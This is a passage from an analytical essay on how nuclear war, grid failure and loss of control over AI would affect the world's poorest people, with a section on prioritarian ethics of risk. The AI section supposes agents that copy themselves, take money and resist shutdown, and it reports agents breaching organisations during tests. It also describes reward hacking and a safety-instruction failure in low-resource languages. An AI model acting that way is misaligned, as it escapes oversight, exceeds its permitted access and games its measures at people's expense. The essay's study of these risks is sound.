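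Xia's team used a climate model to predict the weather after six possible wars. They then used models of farming and fishing to estimate how much food each country would have in the second year, once it had used up its stores. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, bombs hit the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
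|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250, more powerful | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250, more powerful still | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that all international food trade stops and that people eat half of the grain normally fed to animals. Each country then feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 calories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. The calculation uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion and does not directly predict deaths.

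The results depend heavily on the assumption about trade. The team estimates that if all food trade stopped without any war, countries could feed only 94.8 percent of the world's people. About 350 million would go without food, more than in the smallest war, because the war scenario also redirects animal feed to people. If countries shared food equally, wasted none of it and gave people all the crops now used as feed, there would be enough for everyone even after the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot. The 2.5 billion people without food in that scenario would therefore go hungry because of how people used and distributed food.

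### Which countries would lose the most food?

Food production would fall most in the north, where a drop in temperature can end the growing season. The table shows how the food available in some countries would change, again assuming no trade and half of animal feed going to people.

| | 5 million tonnes of soot | 37 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +71% | −60% | −99% |
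| Russia | +25% | −88% | −99% |
| China | −2% | −75% | −100% |
| United Kingdom | +31% | −51% | −94% |
| India | −1% | −5% | −65% |
| Pakistan | −1% | −12% | −84% |

After the smallest war, the United States would have more food than before, because it would stop exporting grain and would feed less grain to animals. After the 37-million-tonne war it would lose well over half its food, while India would lose very little. But these figures cover only the effects of soot on the climate. If India and Pakistan had fought the war, bombing and radiation would also do enormous damage to their farms, roads and ports.

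Poor countries would not always be hit hardest, because many are warm enough to keep growing crops after a smaller war. Among poor countries, those that import much of their food would be in the most danger, and Xia's team names African and Middle Eastern countries as severely affected if trade stops. Rich countries that depend on imported food would be in danger too. EastMojo's *Even a limited nuclear war would starve millions of people* (2022) reports that researchers expect trade to stop for several years and cause especially bad shortages among importers in Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

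After the largest war, most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive by the end of the second year. Australia and New Zealand would do much better because they could still grow wheat, though the researchers expect refugees to arrive there. In a war this large, where people live might matter more than how rich they are.

PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* reports similar results for maize from a more recent crop model, with world production falling 7 percent after a regional war and 80 percent after a global one. Xia's team found falls of 7 percent and around 90 percent for the main crops together. Researchers disagree more about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would send up far less than earlier studies had assumed.

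Xia's team also left out ways people might adapt. Farmers could plant crops that tolerate cold, and factories could produce emergency food such as sugar from wood. Other modelling suggests that doing this quickly could greatly reduce the famine, but it would require working factories. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out that bombed countries would also produce much less fertiliser and pesticide, so harvests would fall by more than they would from cold alone.

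### Farming after a global loss of electricity

Harvests could also collapse without any change in the climate. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimate what would happen if power grids failed around the world for a long time. They list four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a solar storm, an extreme pandemic and coordinated cyberattacks on many countries at once.

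AI could contribute most directly to the cyberattacks, but its link to attacks on this scale is much weaker than its link to ordinary hacking. Moersdorf and colleagues note that attacks on power systems have so far been limited in scope. To cause the disaster they model, attackers would have to disable very different grids in many countries and prevent engineers from repairing them for more than a year.

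The researchers first estimated how yields of wheat, maize, rice and soya depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, taking climate and soil into account. They then removed most of these inputs. In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their tractors and a small stock of fertiliser and pesticide, but pumped irrigation stops. From the second year, the fuel and chemicals are gone, and farmers depend on cattle to pull ploughs and provide manure.

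Industrial farms lose the most. From the second year, yields fall by almost 48 percent in North America and Oceania and by about 44 percent in Europe and South America. Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75 percent. Averaged over both phases, yields fall by about 32 percent in Asia and 26 percent in Africa, where many farmers use little fertiliser or machinery and so their yields depend less on them.

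The African figure is one of the least certain. Data on machinery and pesticides there are sparse, so the researchers had to leave out many areas when they fitted the model. The model also overestimates yields on the least productive land, which may make the poorest farms look safer than they are.

The estimates for all regions leave out seeds, tools and farmers' skills. An Iowa farmer who has never ploughed with an ox might do even worse than estimated. But many smallholders in Kenya and Zambia buy new hybrid maize seed each year, and they would have trouble if seed companies stopped working. Moersdorf and colleagues think most of the missing factors would make the losses larger.

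### Why food importers and subsistence farmers fare differently

A smaller loss of yield does not always mean less hunger, because some places grow far more food than they need. The invented figures below show what a global loss of electricity might do to three places, with food measured as a share of what people need to eat.

| | Food before | Loss | Food after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country that exports grain | 200% | 48% | 104% |
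| Village that uses no fertiliser or machinery | 110% | 5% | 105% |
| Poor city, with 70% from abroad and 50% from nearby farms | 120% | 40% of imports, 26% of local food | 79% |

The rich country loses almost half its harvest but can still feed itself if it stops exporting and can distribute food without electricity. The village is hardly affected because it never used the inputs that were lost. The poor city does worst because it depends on other people's surplus, and it would do worse still if nearby farmers kept more of their harvest for themselves.

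A nuclear winter would remove much of the village's advantage. Cold and darkness damage crops whether or not the farmer uses fertiliser, so the village's location matters most. A subsistence farmer in a warm country might still have a harvest after a smaller war, but one in North Korea would lose nearly everything. Even in warm countries, many smallholders buy part of their food, especially in the months before harvest, so a failure of trade would hurt them too.

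*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to estimate how both disasters would affect trade in wheat, maize, rice and soya. It compares the 37-million-tonne war with the later phase of the infrastructure failure, which cause similar typical losses of wheat. In the model, most countries lose 50 to 100 percent of their food imports after the war and 25 to 50 percent after the infrastructure failure. The war disrupts trade more because the cold hits Russia, Canada and the United States especially hard, and other countries depend on their exports.

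In both disasters, almost every country loses a large part of its imports, even if its own farms do well. The countries whose yields fall least are usually not large exporters, so they have little to sell to the rest. The rice trade holds up better than the wheat trade, mainly because India exports a lot of rice and would stay fairly warm after the war. This would help poor countries that buy Indian rice, as long as India was not itself at war and kept selling.

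The model does not include prices or export bans. It cuts a country's exports by the same percentage as its yields, whereas a real government would probably feed its own people first. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of grain, eats 60 and exports 40. If its harvest falls by 30 percent, its exports fall to 28 tonnes in the model, but they would fall to 10 if its people kept eating 60. Importers would then compete for a quarter of the old supply, and richer ones would probably outbid the poorest.

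## Would loss of control over AI strike everyone alike?

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. It could kill everyone, cause a disaster that many people survive, or leave people alive but with less and less say over how governments and companies treat them. Abungu and colleagues urge poorer countries to take the danger seriously because developers have no foolproof way to make the most advanced models act on good values. They think loss of control could kill many people and possibly cause human extinction.

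Whether the poor would suffer most depends on which of these outcomes occurs. "Worst-off" here mainly means the people with the lowest incomes today, though extinction also raises the question of who is worst off over a whole life.

### What would each person lose in extinction?

In an extinction, everyone has the same chance of dying and nobody is left to recover. The worst-off could therefore be hit hardest only by losing more than others, and whether they would depends on what we count as a loss.

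Suppose again that the 18-year-old in a poor country would otherwise live to 65 and the 48-year-old in a rich country to 86. She lives on $3 a day and he lives on $60, and neither income changes. Well-being again rises with the logarithm of income, with a life on $1 a day valued at zero.

| | 18-year-old on $3 a day | 48-year-old on $60 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Years lost | 47 | 38 |
| Share of a whole life lost | 72% | 44% |
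| Well-being lost | 52 | 156 |
| Well-being already enjoyed | 20 | 197 |

The poorer person loses more years and a larger share of her life, but the richer person loses three times as much well-being because, under the formula, a year on $3 a day is worth about a quarter of a year on $60.

Even without the formula, we can see that the richer person loses more if a year of his life contains at least 24 percent more well-being than a year of hers (47 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.24). When surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the averages are around 4 in many of the poorest countries and around 7 in the richest, which suggests that the real gap is wider than 24 percent. But nobody knows which point on that scale marks a life with no value, so the ratio of these averages is only a rough guide.

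The table also ignores economic growth, which matters more to the young, so it leaves out much of what the poorer person would lose in an extinction. If her income grew by 5 percent a year, she would be living on nearly $30 a day by 65, and her loss would be about 105 units. With growth of 1 percent a year, the richer person's loss would be about 163 units, or one and a half times hers instead of three times.

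The poorer person would also have had only about a tenth as much well-being as the richer person by the time she died. This doesn't make her loss any larger, though some moral views would give it more weight.

The years of life lost can differ much more within a poor country than between these two people. If everyone died tomorrow, a two-year-old who would otherwise die of malaria at four would lose two years, while her healthy sister might lose more than 60. The 82-year-old dentist with weeks to live would lose only those weeks. So people who are worst off because they are dying lose the least from extinction, which is also why Bostrom expects them to favour an early launch. Counting people not yet born would shift the losses towards poor countries, where most births take place, but a person-affecting view leaves those people out.

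All this assumes that everyone dies at about the same time. If extinction took 20 years, people with money could probably buy food and shelter for longer, so the poor would lose more years of life.

### Whom would a partial loss of control reach first?

If AI agents copied themselves across many data centres, took money from bank accounts and blocked attempts to switch them off, people who rely on digital systems would probably notice first. Their wages, medical records and food deliveries all depend on computers. Disconnecting the data centres to stop the agents might hurt these people too, because it would stop the services that run there. The agents would also have most reason to disable the governments and companies able to shut them down, most of which are in rich countries and China.

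OpenAI said that agents it was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The direct victims were organisations with networked computers, which fits the idea that the digitally exposed are harmed first, but we can infer little from these incidents about who would suffer in a much larger disaster.

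People in poor countries might still suffer more once the harm reached them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) argues that although AI may be less widespread in Africa, its risks could be more severe there because of existing weaknesses and a lack of resources. Ireri and colleagues report, for example, that only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage.

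Being offline also protects people less than it seems to. Ireri and colleagues point out that foreign organisations can use AI to make decisions about people who don't know the system exists. AI-generated falsehoods can also spread by radio, text message and word of mouth among people who can't easily check them.

Weak infrastructure can also make it harder to keep control of an AI system. Suppose a clinic relies on an AI agent to manage its drug supplies, and a supervisor in the capital has to approve unusual orders. If the connection fails, she may be unable to stop a mistake that her counterpart in London would catch within minutes. A power cut could disable the alarm meant to warn her. Ireri and colleagues therefore recommend designs that fail safely even when no human can intervene.

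### Would AI go wrong in different ways in poor countries?

AI systems are misaligned when they pursue something other than what people intended. Ireri and colleagues ask whether Africa might produce its own kinds of misalignment and conclude that the continent is more likely to expose failures that could happen anywhere.

This conclusion is based on how developers build a model. Training adjusts the model to score well on some measure, using the same mathematics everywhere. If the measure is a poor substitute for the real goal, the model may exploit the difference, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model rewarded for reducing a clinic's recorded complications might learn to discourage staff from recording them, whether the clinic is in Lagos or London.

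African developers also mostly use the same model designs as everyone else, with the same built-in tendencies. Those tendencies can lead a model to learn the wrong goal when that goal matches the right one during training.

The data differ most. Languages, customs and living conditions vary between places, so a model may encounter situations in Africa that its training did not prepare it for. Ireri and colleagues see this as a case of distributional shift, the general problem of a model working in conditions unlike those it learned from. They reason that all human data come from one broad distribution, because people everywhere share basic needs and abilities.

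This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and it concerns kinds of failure without addressing how often they happen. Suppose a model ignores a safety instruction in one in 10,000 conversations in English but one in 1,000 in Hausa, because its training data included much less Hausa. The failure has the same mechanism in both languages, but Hausa speakers encounter it ten times as often. Ireri and colleagues accept that neglected languages and unusual economic conditions could bring out hidden failures in this way, and that the consequences could be worse where health systems are already under strain.

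However, the flaw might also harm people who don't speak the language in which it was found. If someone found that a model would explain how to make a toxic agent when asked in a neglected language, an attacker in Texas could use a translation tool to ask in that language. Better testing in African languages would therefore help protect people in rich countries too.

### How could people lose influence without an AI takeover?

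AI might also weaken people's control gradually, without rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need them. Companies need people as workers and customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army.

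People also influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' need for people may matter even more, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

AI could remove that need gradually. A company that keeps human workers after its rivals have replaced theirs may go out of business, and a government that refuses to automate its army may fall behind its enemies. As wages shrink, people have less money to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, so the government depends less on healthy and educated citizens. If machines can also do the work of police and soldiers, a ruler no longer has to worry that police or soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

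Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out when no one is left to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

One remedy is to tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could make people even more dependent on the government just as it loses its reasons to listen to them. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, raises the same concern that governments funded by AI will stop caring for citizens, and concludes that governments should pass such taxes before this happens. The two views are compatible, because a tax passed while voters still have power might last but isn't guaranteed to.

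The harm would depend on how much control people lost. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be rich but have little influence over an economy devoted mostly to AI systems' own activities. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction.

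Most of this would happen too slowly to count as a catastrophe in the sense of sudden harm, but it could lead to one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that make society less resilient until some event triggers a disaster. In its model, widespread use of AI pushes people out of viable jobs until they cannot afford what they need to survive.

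The early stages could favour people with good access to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete against people using AI assistants before they compete against AI working alone. If so, an illustrator in Kinshasa with a slow connection could lose her customers to an AI-assisted illustrator in Toronto well before AI could do the whole job.

### Would people let this happen?

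Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds Kulveit and colleagues' scenario hard to believe because it leaves out social conflict. In his view, it includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do to them, just as bank customers who expect a collapse can cause one. Strikes, political movements and bans could change the course of events long before AI replaces most workers.

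The criticism is partly fair. Societies have often restricted technologies they feared, and a forecast that extends present trends can easily miss a backlash. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI would help governments predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth, but these don't show that resistance would succeed.

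Even a successful revolt against disempowerment in the countries that build AI could leave people in poor countries no better protected. Voters in rich countries might force their governments to share the profits of AI but keep the money at home. A Malawian farmer cannot vote in American elections or go on strike at a Californian company. Her own government may have no large AI companies to tax, and the foreign ones may have little to lose by leaving.

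### Would automated systems overlook the poorest?

Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that many people in poorer countries could lose access to the economy before AI can do their work. They expect AI systems to take over more decisions about loans, insurance, contracts and public spending. Such systems work best with people who have stable identities and detailed digital records. People without these are economically invisible, meaning the system cannot check who they are, what they produce or how risky it would be to deal with them.

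A bank's AI system might reject a loan application from a woman who grows good tomatoes and sells them for cash, because she has no sales records. Without the loan she can't buy a pump, so she has too few tomatoes to supply the supermarket whose receipts would have given her a record. Her next application fails for the same reason. She now has less chance of earning more from her tomatoes, even though they are as good as ever and nobody has automated tomato farming.

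Lechuga López and Lara expect rich and well-connected people in poorer countries to stay part of the AI-driven economy while those at the bottom lose contact with it, so whole countries would not drop out together. In their worst case, machines make most human labour unnecessary, and the outside world needs nothing from these places except land and natural resources, which it can extract with few local workers. They think a less extreme version, in which exclusion deepens gradually, is the most likely future.

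They offer no test of the hypothesis, and AI could also have the opposite effect. Checking on a small borrower costs almost as much as checking on a large one, so banks have always avoided people like the tomato grower. AI might make those checks cheap by talking to her in her own language and judging her crop from photographs, and a bank might then consider lending to her for the first time. Mobile payments have already given millions of poor people in Kenya and elsewhere a financial record.

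Many of the poorest people have never had a bank loan or an insurance policy, so being invisible to these systems would leave them roughly where they are now. The hypothesis is more worrying for people who depend on informal arrangements that could disappear. The tomato grower, for example, loses a customer if a purchasing system that accepts only registered suppliers replaces the human buyer who knows her.

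### Do people with little power have less left to lose?

One could argue that gradual disempowerment would mostly hurt people in rich democracies, because they have the most influence to lose. An office worker in Denmark has a vote that counts, a union and a good salary, while a landless labourer under a corrupt dictatorship has none of these. Her government already ignores her, so she has little influence to lose.

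The labourer might even gain. Suppose AI makes the world so rich that everyone receives $30 a day, but people lose all real control over politics. That would be terrible for the Dane, who would have less money and less freedom. But it could greatly improve the life of someone on $3 a day who never had much control, provided the payments reached her country and continued.

These invented figures show daily income for an office worker with savings and state benefits and for a labourer who lives almost entirely on her wages. Without such benefits, the labourer has less to fall back on.

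| | Office worker | Landless labourer |
|---|---|---|
| Income now | $90 | $3 |
| Part that comes from wages | $54 | $2.70 |
| Income if wages halve | $63 | $1.65 |
| Income if wages disappear | $36 | $0.30 |

If wages disappeared, the office worker would lose 60 percent of his income and the labourer 90 percent, a loss she probably would not survive. The office worker would probably lose his wages first. The labourer might keep hers for years longer, but only until cheap robots could do her work.

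A farmer with her own land, by contrast, can eat what she grows even if nobody wants to hire her, so her main danger is losing the land. The competition for land and energy that Kulveit and colleagues worry about matters most here, because many poor farmers have no formal title to their fields. A government that needs their taxes, votes or soldiers has some reason not to evict them. If it needs none of these and a mining company wants the site, they have little protection left.

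The same is true of political power. People in a democracy can vote as well as withhold their labour, while people under a dictatorship mostly depend on the ruler's need for workers and loyal soldiers. That need is a weak protection, and many rulers have been brutal despite it. But losing it would harm them more than it would harm people who can also go to court or vote the government out.

Countries that live on oil give some idea of what happens when a government has less need of its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues treat these rentier states as a present-day parallel to states funded by AI. The results vary widely. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Kuwait gives its citizens little power compared with Norway but pays for generous public services, which the migrant workers who make up much of its population share only in part. Equatorial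 Guinea became rich on paper while most of its people stayed poor. So income that doesn't depend on citizens' work need not lead to neglect, but the danger seems greater where institutions are already weak when the money arrives. (None of these governments could do without human police and soldiers, as an AI-run state might.)

Lechuga López and Lara observe that colonial powers needed the labour of the people they ruled, while an AI-run economy might not. This need gave those people some leverage, but it was also why colonial powers forced them to work in mines and on plantations. A village whose labour nobody needs may therefore be better off than one whose people are forced to work, as long as it can feed itself and has nothing that outsiders want to take.

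The argument that the poor would lose their last protection is therefore strongest for people who have no land or savings and whose government already ignores them. It is weaker for farmers on land that nobody else wants, and it fails if the wealth from AI reaches everyone.

### How likely do experts think these outcomes are?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they took practical, affordable precautions. The average estimates for the risks closest to loss of control and disempowerment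 were as follows.

| | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |

These are high numbers, but "catastrophic" here covers a wide range of harm. More than a million deaths would count, and so would a financial loss above $100 billion or severe damage to democracy or privacy worldwide. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005, so an AI disaster could count as catastrophic without killing many people. The category also includes threats to humanity's existence, so the figures do not separate extinction from disasters with survivors. We also cannot add the figures together to get an overall risk, because one event could fall under several headings.

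Forecasting tournaments that counted only much deadlier outcomes produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, with a threshold of around 800 million deaths, and roughly 3 percent for human extinction from AI this century. The difference comes partly from the definition and partly from who answered. Specialists in a risk tend to give higher estimates than people with a good forecasting record, and the experts in this survey rated only the risks they knew most about. The forecasters may have known less about the technology, though. There have been no disasters of this kind to show which group is closer to the truth.

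The experts surveyed also rated how vulnerable different groups are, but their ratings don't show whether the poor are the most vulnerable. They rated people who use AI and members of the public affected by it as highly vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power and data as having low vulnerability. The affected public could include both a banker in Zurich and a farmer in Niger. Among industries, they considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable, and rated the group that includes farming, construction and manufacturing much lower.

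That ranking doesn't show that poor countries, where more people farm, would be safer. The study's definition of vulnerability combines how much a group depends on AI with how badly it would suffer if something went wrong. A farmer who scores low because she doesn't use AI could still be in great danger from a disaster that starts elsewhere. The panel was also poorly placed to judge her situation. Of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, 167 were from North America or Europe and two were from Africa.

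## Does giving priority to the worse-off favour caution?

Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse-off, but this alone doesn't tell them whether AI companies should slow down. The answer depends on who would gain and who would lose, and on how to treat risk, which prioritarians disagree about. If the poor would suffer most from an AI catastrophe, prioritarians might have reason to favour slowing down. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks the worse-off also have the most to gain from an early launch.

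### The prioritarian formula

Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, describe the view as a rule for scoring outcomes:

value of an outcome = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

Here w₁ is one person's well-being, w₂ is another's, and so on through the population. The function f is concave, which means it rises more and more slowly as well-being increases. Utilitarians add up well-being without applying f.

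The square root is a convenient choice for f. Take one person whose well-being is 25 and another whose well-being is 100. An extra unit raises the poorer person's root from 5 to 5.10 and the richer person's from 10 to 10.05, so it counts about twice as much for the poorer person. (The units are invented. Until the discussion of whole lives below, they measure how well someone's life will go from now on, and immediate death counts as zero.)

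Because the formula doesn't compare people with one another, prioritarians can treat extinction simply as a loss. Egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, have to say that extinction would be better in one respect, however terrible it was overall, because if everyone died, nobody would be worse off than anyone else. Otsuka and Voorhoeve defend egalitarianism in *Equality versus Priority* and accept awkward implications of this kind.

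### Gains and losses get the same weight

Giving priority to the worse-off adds weight to their losses as well as their gains, so it cannot turn a small change that is good for the poor into one that is bad for them. This priority matters only when the interests of the poor and the rich conflict.

The table shows four invented policies and their effects on these two people.

| Change for the person at 25 | Change for the person at 100 | Plain total | Total with the poorer person's change doubled |
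|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| −2 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| +2 | +3 | +5 | +7 |
| −2 | −3 | −5 | −7 |

Giving priority to the poor can tip the decision towards an early launch if launching early helps them at the expense of the rich, and towards waiting if it harms them and helps the rich. If an early launch helps both groups or harms both, priority makes no difference. Advocates of speed and caution could therefore give the poor the same extra weight and disagree only about whether cures and disasters would reach the poor.

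But launching advanced AI might make someone's life far better or far worse, and we wouldn't know which in advance. Under a concave function, a large loss counts for more than an equally large gain.

### Two ways to deal with risk

Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, call this the "ex ante/ex post" problem. Ex ante prioritarians apply f to each person's expected well-being. Ex post prioritarians apply f to each person's well-being in every possible outcome and then average the results, weighted by probability.

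Suppose that launching AI would give the poor person at 25 an even chance of ending up at 49 or at 4. Her expected well-being would be 26.5. The two calculations are

ex ante: √26.5 ≈ 5.15, which is more than √25 = 5

ex post: (√49 + √4) ÷ 2 = (7 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4.5, which is less than 5

So ex ante prioritarians accept the gamble and ex post prioritarians refuse it. They have the same facts and use the same square root.

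Suppose the possible results are 100 and 16. Her expected well-being is 58, which has a square root of about 7.6, and the average of the two square roots is 7. Both kinds of prioritarian accept the gamble, although it might leave her worse off than she is today.

This gamble has both a milder bad outcome and a better good one. To isolate the effect of the upside, we can keep the bad outcome at 4 and the odds even, and ask how good the other outcome has to be before each kind of prioritarian accepts the gamble.

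| Function | Weight of a unit at 25, compared with one at 100 | Ex ante: good outcome must exceed | Ex post: good outcome must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (no priority) | 1 | 46 | 46 |
| √w | 2 | 46 | 64 |
| ln w | 4 | 46 | 156 |
| −1/w | 16 | 46 | Nothing is good enough |

Stronger priority makes ex post prioritarians more cautious about a single person's gamble, but has no effect on ex ante prioritarians. With the function −1/w, the ex post prioritarian refuses the gamble even if the good outcome is a million, because the function never rises above zero and no gain could make up for the fall to 4.

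Bostrom gives extra weight to people's interests in an early launch, which is ex ante reasoning. But many ex post prioritarians could agree with him if the upside were as large as he hopes. Under the square root, a large enough gain can outweigh a substantial risk of death. The logarithm falls without limit as well-being approaches zero, so an ex post prioritarian who used it would refuse any gamble with the slightest chance of immediate death. Few people would accept that, since crossing a road carries such a chance.

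### Should prioritarians refuse a gamble that is good for everyone?

Rabinowicz (2001) defends the ex post approach in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, and Adler and Norheim use it when they extend the formula to policies with uncertain results. Critics point out that this approach can recommend an option that is worse in expectation for everyone affected.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve imagine a parent with one healthy child, Cathy, who has a 50 percent chance of developing a serious disability. The family can move to a city, where she could get specialist treatment if she needed it, or to a suburb, where she would thrive if she stayed healthy. They cannot move again.

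| | Cathy stays healthy | Cathy becomes disabled | Expected well-being | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 | 7.00 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 | 6.92 |

An ex post prioritarian using the square root chooses the city, though the suburb is slightly better for Cathy in expectation and nobody else's interests are at stake. Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure well-being so that a rational person acting in her own interest would choose the option with the highest expected well-being. The numbers therefore already reflect any caution that would be sensible for Cathy's own sake. Otsuka and Voorhoeve also object that ex post prioritarians treat a risk within one life as if it were a conflict between two people. If one child has to lose so that another can gain, the loser has a complaint that Cathy would not have, because Cathy had a chance of the gain herself.

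The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture started the modern debate about prioritarianism, rejected this objection in 2012. He held that a benefit can matter more because of how badly off the recipient would otherwise be, even if she is the only person affected. Adler and Holtug (2025), in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, describe an assumption that would remove the conflict. Suppose it is rational for people to be cautious about well-being itself, so that a gamble is good for someone only if it raises the expected value of a concave function of her well-being. If we also treat everyone impartially and prefer whatever is better for everyone, we get prioritarianism with that same function. The poor person at 25 would then have reasons of her own to refuse an even chance of 49 or 4. But this reply requires giving up the measure of well-being that Otsuka and Voorhoeve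 use.

Ex ante prioritarians have a different problem. Suppose two people are at 25, and a coin toss will decide which of them rises to 49 and which falls to 4. Each can expect 26.5, so ex ante prioritarians accept the toss. But however the coin lands, the sum of the two people's square roots will be 9, compared with 10 without the toss. An ex ante prioritarian who saw the result before the plan took effect would therefore want to cancel it, whichever side was up.

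Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) use this reasoning in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* to argue that we should sometimes reject an option that gives everyone better prospects. If we know we would reject a plan once we learned who would lose, we should reject it now. One of their examples is a 2009 decision about whether to recommend mammograms. Screening might be slightly bad for each woman in expectation, because of false alarms and needless treatment, but greatly help the few who would otherwise do worst.

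This argument applies well to an AI catastrophe with winners and losers, such as one that enriched the owners of AI companies and left millions of others hungry, but not to a launch after which everyone rises to 49 together or falls to 4 together. If a prioritarian learned that such a launch would go well, they would want it to go ahead, so we cannot say in advance that full information would lead us to refuse. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection is also strongest in this case, because the launch improves everyone's prospects and nobody gains at someone else's expense. The case for ex post caution is therefore stronger for disasters that harm the poor in particular than for extinction.

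That doesn't settle the matter in favour of ex ante prioritarianism. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object to every form of prioritarianism they consider, and ex ante prioritarians still have to explain why they would accept the coin toss.

### Can sharing a risk equally make a catastrophe more likely?

If the poor face most of the danger from AI, spreading the danger more evenly seems fairer. But Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) proves that a preference for equal risks can conflict with a wish to avoid catastrophes.

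Suppose a factory is certain to kill one of its two workers, and we know which one. The owners could redesign it so that each worker has an independent 50 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths would still be one, and the risk would be equal. However, there would be a 25 percent chance that nobody died and a 25 percent chance that both did. Let u(n) be how good or bad it is for n people to die. Anyone who judges policies by the number of deaths, and who prefers the redesign, must then believe that

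¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

and therefore that u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1). This means preferring an even gamble between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. Someone averse to catastrophes has the opposite preference.

The conflict looks similar with more people. If 100 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of dying, there is a 37 percent chance nobody dies but a 26 percent chance two or more do. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a follow-up in the same journal, asked people to choose between the certain death of one unknown person and independent risks of this kind.

 
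Most of them, as *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports, were averse to catastrophe and did not favour the equal risks.

Keeney assumes that one person's death does not make another's more likely. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this assumption limits how far his result applies to real catastrophes, and extends the result to risks that depend on each other. The two workers can have equal risks in several ways.

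| How the workers' fates are linked | Each worker's risk | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 50% | 25% |
| A coin decides which one dies | 50% | 0% |
| They live or die together | 50% | 50% |

If every country relied on the same AI system, a single fault that led to loss of control might reach all of them, so the risk would be fairly equal and the potential catastrophe very large. If one region tried the system first, its people would face more of the early danger, but the rest of the world might be able to help them and learn from what went wrong. It would be unfair to choose a poor region for the trial just because its people had little power to object.

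*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* distinguishes how fairly risks are distributed from how fairly deaths are distributed. Ex ante prioritarians give some weight to the fair distribution of risks. Suppose 100 people each have a well-being of 25, death counts as 0, and one policy would kill ten known people while another would give everyone a 10 percent chance of dying. Ex ante prioritarians who add up the square roots of people's expected well-being get 90 × √25 = 450 for the known deaths and 100 × √22.5 ≈ 474 for the shared risk, so they prefer the shared risk. Ex post prioritarians take the square roots of people's final well-being instead, so they get an expected total of 450 in both cases and are indifferent.

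Neither approach gives extra weight to avoiding one huge disaster. If 100 people each face a 10 percent risk of death, the totals are the same whether about ten die separately or there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 die together. A prioritarian who thinks the single disaster is worse needs another reason, such as the collapse of the institutions that survivors depend on or the loss of future generations.

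### What changes over a whole life?

The numbers so far cover only the future. Prioritarians who judge people by their whole lives also count past well-being, which a disaster cannot reduce.

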